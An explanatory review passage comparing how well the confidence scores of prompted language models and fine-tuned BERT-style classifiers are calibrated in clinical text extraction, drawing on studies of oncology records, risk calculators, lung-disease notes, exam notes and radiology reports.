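Two results show variation that the matching rule can't explain. GPT-5-mini judged every section of the drug labels in the same way, yet the results for paediatric use were much worse than for the other sections. Every radiology category was scored by exact matching, yet uncertain findings had several times the ECE of the others. To settle the larger question, researchers could have a model judge the radiology entities and have physicians annotate some of the drug labels.

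### Eleven models on the same patient records

The direction can also change from one model to another on the same text. Saukkoriipi and colleagues gave language models the full records of 183 Finnish patients and asked about such things as the side of a tumour or its hormone receptors. In one test, 11 open-weight models chose from fixed answers, which gave each choice a probability. Six models were overconfident on average and five were underconfident, though one of the five was very close to zero. These six show the range:

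| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.5% | 0.238 | +0.114 |
| MedGemma 4B | 73.9% | 0.156 | −0.007 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.1% | 0.045 | +0.023 |
| MedGemma 27B | 93.7% | 0.193 | −0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.7% | 0.123 | −0.123 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 0.039 | +0.038 |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training. At 27 billion parameters, the two models were almost equally accurate, but MedGemma's average confidence was only about 74%. A hospital that accepted only answers with confidence above 90% would send many of MedGemma's correct answers to reviewers. The signed gap between MedGemma 4B's confidence and its accuracy was nearly zero only because large overconfidence on some answers cancelled out large underconfidence on others.

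The test was easier than ordinary practice because Saukkoriipi and colleagues removed the 242 questions that the oncologist answered differently the second time. Those questions were probably among the most ambiguous. Including them would probably have lowered accuracy, and every model would then have looked more overconfident unless its confidence also fell.

The researchers also had an oncologist review the 78 free-text answers from Llama 3.1 70B that an automatic grader had marked wrong. Of these, 15 were actually correct, 15 contained unimportant errors, and 48 contained clinically significant ones, but ECE would count them all the same way.

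### Unknown is not the same as absent

Medical risk scores show why an extractor needs to separate "absent" from "unknown". The HEART score for chest pain places patients with 0 to 3 points at low risk and those with 4 to 6 at moderate risk. Suppose the findings in a note total 2 points, but the note omits the troponin result, which can add up to 2 more. The patient could be at low or moderate risk, but a program that treats the missing result as normal will choose low risk without any warning.

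In *Unknown is not normal*, the emergency physician Nicolás Vera Zúñiga used 1,200 synthetic cases and six medical calculators to measure the harm of treating missing facts as normal. A language model labeled each fact as present, absent or unknown. Code computed which risk categories were still possible and queried a simulated clinician only for facts that could change the category. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extractor, this system put 99.4% of patients in the right category and 0.1% in one that was too low. Treating missing facts as normal cut accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a category.

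The extracted facts themselves had well-calibrated confidence. Vera Zúñiga used stated confidence for Haiku and token probabilities for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that ran on a laptop:

| Extractor | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.002 |

Haiku's result shows that stated confidence can work well on an easy, carefully structured task. The model had to quote the words supporting each fact, and the program discarded any fact whose quotation didn't appear in the note.

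However, good calibration did not prevent the errors behind the 8.5% figure, which arose when the program filled in facts that the model had correctly left unknown. ECE also excluded the 17% of documented negatives that Qwen labelled as unknown, because it covers only facts marked as present or absent. In this system the clinician could supply the missing answer, but a database would have no record that the patient had denied the symptom.

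Vera Zúñiga also tested whether confidence could be used to find the remaining errors. The clinician confirmed any extracted value that mattered to the decision and had a recalibrated confidence below a chosen threshold. With Haiku and a threshold of 0.95, this took about 18 confirmations over all 1,200 cases and caught nine errors. Raising the threshold to 0.99 caught 19 errors but took about 989 confirmations, which is almost a hundred more for each additional error.

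Performance on real notes would probably be worse. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the synthetic notes from lists of facts, and a small comparison with notes written by Qwen suggested that Haiku did about 3 points better on notes from its own family of models. On 584 published case reports, Haiku's extracted facts agreed with the reference 86% of the time, although the reference contains known errors. Vera Zúñiga didn't report calibration on those reports, but if Haiku's average confidence was 0.98, it would look overconfident by 12 points.

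#### When the prompt defines silence as "no"

When a note doesn't mention something, some researchers deliberately count the answer as "no". Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, asked 12 models ten yes-or-no questions about the notes of 100 patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that often scar the lungs. In the prompt about hospital stays, they told the models to answer "no" if the note mentioned none. Seven of the models were about as accurate as the three physicians, who averaged 96.2%.

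This rule is clear and easy to score, but "no" can mean either that the patient was never in hospital or that the doctor didn't record the stay. If a model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.98, that may be well calibrated as a claim about the note but much too high as a claim about the patient. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and consistency over ten runs, but not calibration. A registry that uses such a rule should label the field "hospital stay documented", so that later users don't take a missing record to mean the patient was never in hospital.

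### A fine-tuned model that became underconfident

Fine-tuning a language model for clinical extraction doesn't always make it overconfident. Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, trained Mistral Nemo to find listed features in notes that medical students wrote during a licensing exam. After ordinary fine-tuning, they added a second stage that penalized the model for invented or missed features when its confidence was high. These are the results of the second stage with 100 training notes:

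| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.819 | 0.986 |
| Average confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.060 | 0.147 |
| Brier score | 0.087 | 0.036 |

The model improved greatly while its average confidence stayed the same. By the end, confidence was about 15 points below F1, which accounts for almost all of the ECE of 0.147. The Brier score still improved because the model made far fewer errors.

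The training method probably explains the flat confidence. It penalized excessive confidence in wrong answers but didn't reward higher confidence in right ones. Abumelha and colleagues also adjusted the token probability for length and added random noise to produce the confidence figure.

Abumelha and colleagues argue that underconfidence is the safer error in medicine. That is usually true, but it leads to unnecessary checking. At the end of training, features with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 had an F1 of at least 0.93, and those above 0.9 had an F1 of 0.98. A hospital that accepted only features above 0.9 would therefore pay people to check many that were right. Recalibration could raise the scores, but they would still be of little use for finding errors.

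The calibration figures also have limits. The researchers gave each feature partial credit for overlapping text instead of marking it right or wrong. The model trained on 100 notes also scored lower on separate test notes, with an F1 of 0.952 to 0.973 under two other matching rules, compared with the final F1 of 0.986, so its calibration on new notes may differ.

The study reports accuracy but not calibration for a fine-tuned encoder, DeBERTa. DeBERTa's F1 was about 0.96 in earlier work on the same exam notes. The language model scored 0.968 to 0.973 with 700 training notes and a rule that required half the words to overlap.

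### Confidence in case classification

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compared several sources of confidence on clinical cases. The models chose a diagnosis from a short list, which is closer to labelling a document than to extracting facts, and some cases required medical inference.

The researchers also proposed a new method. For each possible diagnosis, a language model writes invented case descriptions. The program compares them with the real case and gives more probability to diagnoses whose invented cases resemble it. The table shows results on published case reports with seven possible diagnoses. AUROC here measures how well the spread of probability over the diagnoses separated right answers from wrong ones:

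| Source of confidence | ECE, six models | ECE, without the two weakest | AUROC, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.333 | 0.13 | 0.760 |
| Stated confidence | 0.157 | 0.09 | 0.695 |
| Agreement among eight prompts | 0.213 | 0.13 | 0.694 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.187 | 0.15 | 0.584 |
| Invented cases | 0.032 | 0.02 | 0.923 |

Two weak models, AlpaCare and Orca, distort the averages for the older methods. With token probabilities, AlpaCare was right on 5.4% of cases and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.91, so it was almost certain of nearly every wrong answer. Without these two models, the differences between methods are much smaller, but the new method still has the lowest ECE.

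Stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probabilities but ranked answers less well, as in some comparisons on general and medical questions. Agreement among repeated answers was barely better than chance at finding errors. One likely reason is the models' low temperature setting, which makes repeated answers very similar.

Sharma and colleagues tested a simple classifier that turns each case into a vector and compares it with a typical vector for each diagnosis, but they didn't test a fine-tuned encoder. After temperature scaling on labelled cases, the simple classifier had an ECE of 0.0145 and an AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.0166 and 0.922 for the new method with Mistral. A developer with labelled cases may therefore get good calibration with far fewer resources. Sharma and colleagues say that when labels are plentiful, a fine-tuned encoder with recalibration is a strong choice that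 uses fewer resources.

The method also made confident errors. On a set of synthetic descriptions of mouth lesions, all 12 of its mistakes were cancers that it classified as mucoceles, which are harmless cysts. It gave these wrong diagnoses an average probability of 0.889, so a threshold that sent only uncertain cases to doctors would have missed many of these errors.

### Both kinds of system on the same notes

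As of early December 2026, no published study of clinical extraction appears to have measured the calibration of prompted language models and fine-tuned classifiers on the same notes. The closest is *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, which tested both kinds of system on whether a report's conclusion matched its findings.

One study trained BERT models on about 25,000 reports from Oxford hospitals and compared them with prompted large language models. The test used other reports with errors introduced, for example by changing "left" to "right" or "mild" to "severe". The best prompted model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, an average that gives errors and correct reports equal weight. A BERT model with 15 million parameters reached 94.4%. The BERT models with at least six layers were also better calibrated than the prompted models. When the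 prompted models stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave a 4 or 5 more than 99% of the time.

This is good evidence for fine-tuned classifiers when a hospital has thousands of reports from the same source. It doesn't show that their probabilities would be accurate in daily use, because 74% of the test reports contained an error. At that rate, about 98% of the reports that the 15-million-parameter model flagged did contain an error. If only 4% of reports contained errors, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that only about 40% of the flagged reports contained one. The hospital would need to recalibrate the model on reports with a realistic error rate.

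Studies comparing the two kinds of system on extraction have mostly measured accuracy. *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (2024; journal version 2026) used 1,588 notes from four sources to compare BERT with LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3 at finding problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, and details such as negation and certainty. With plenty of training notes, the LLaMA models' F1 was only about 1% higher than BERT's for entities and 1.5% to 3.7% higher for relations. With few training notes, and on notes from a source not used in training, the largest LLaMA model scored more than 7% higher than BERT for entities and 4% higher for relations. The LLaMA models were up to 28 times slower than BERT.

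These results cover accuracy, transfer to new notes and computing requirements, not calibration. The researchers had fine-tuned both kinds of model, training the LLaMA models on labelled extractions, so the comparison doesn't show how a prompted model without such training would do.

Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, did compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned classifier. Both had to decide whether patients with epilepsy had recently been free of seizures. The classifier, a clinical version of BERT, learned from 700 notes by epilepsy specialists. The prompted model was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, which is now several generations old:

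| Author of the note | Fine-tuned BERT | Prompted Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialist | 84% | 74–76% |
| Other neurologist | 67% | 76% |
| Other clinician | 52% | 49% |

Ojemann and colleagues found that BERT did better than Llama 2 on the kind of notes BERT had been trained on. On notes by other neurologists, BERT's accuracy fell by 17 points and Llama 2 did better. BERT would have stayed calibrated only if its average confidence had also fallen by 17 points. The study measured accuracy and speed, so it doesn't show whether that happened.

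Fine-tuned classifiers may not stay well calibrated on new tasks. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) tested decision models built from small biomedical encoders. They had low expected calibration error (ECE) on the tasks they were trained on, but several were poorly calibrated on new ones. The paper's clinical tests were small and came from a single hospital system, and on long notes the models did little better than chance.
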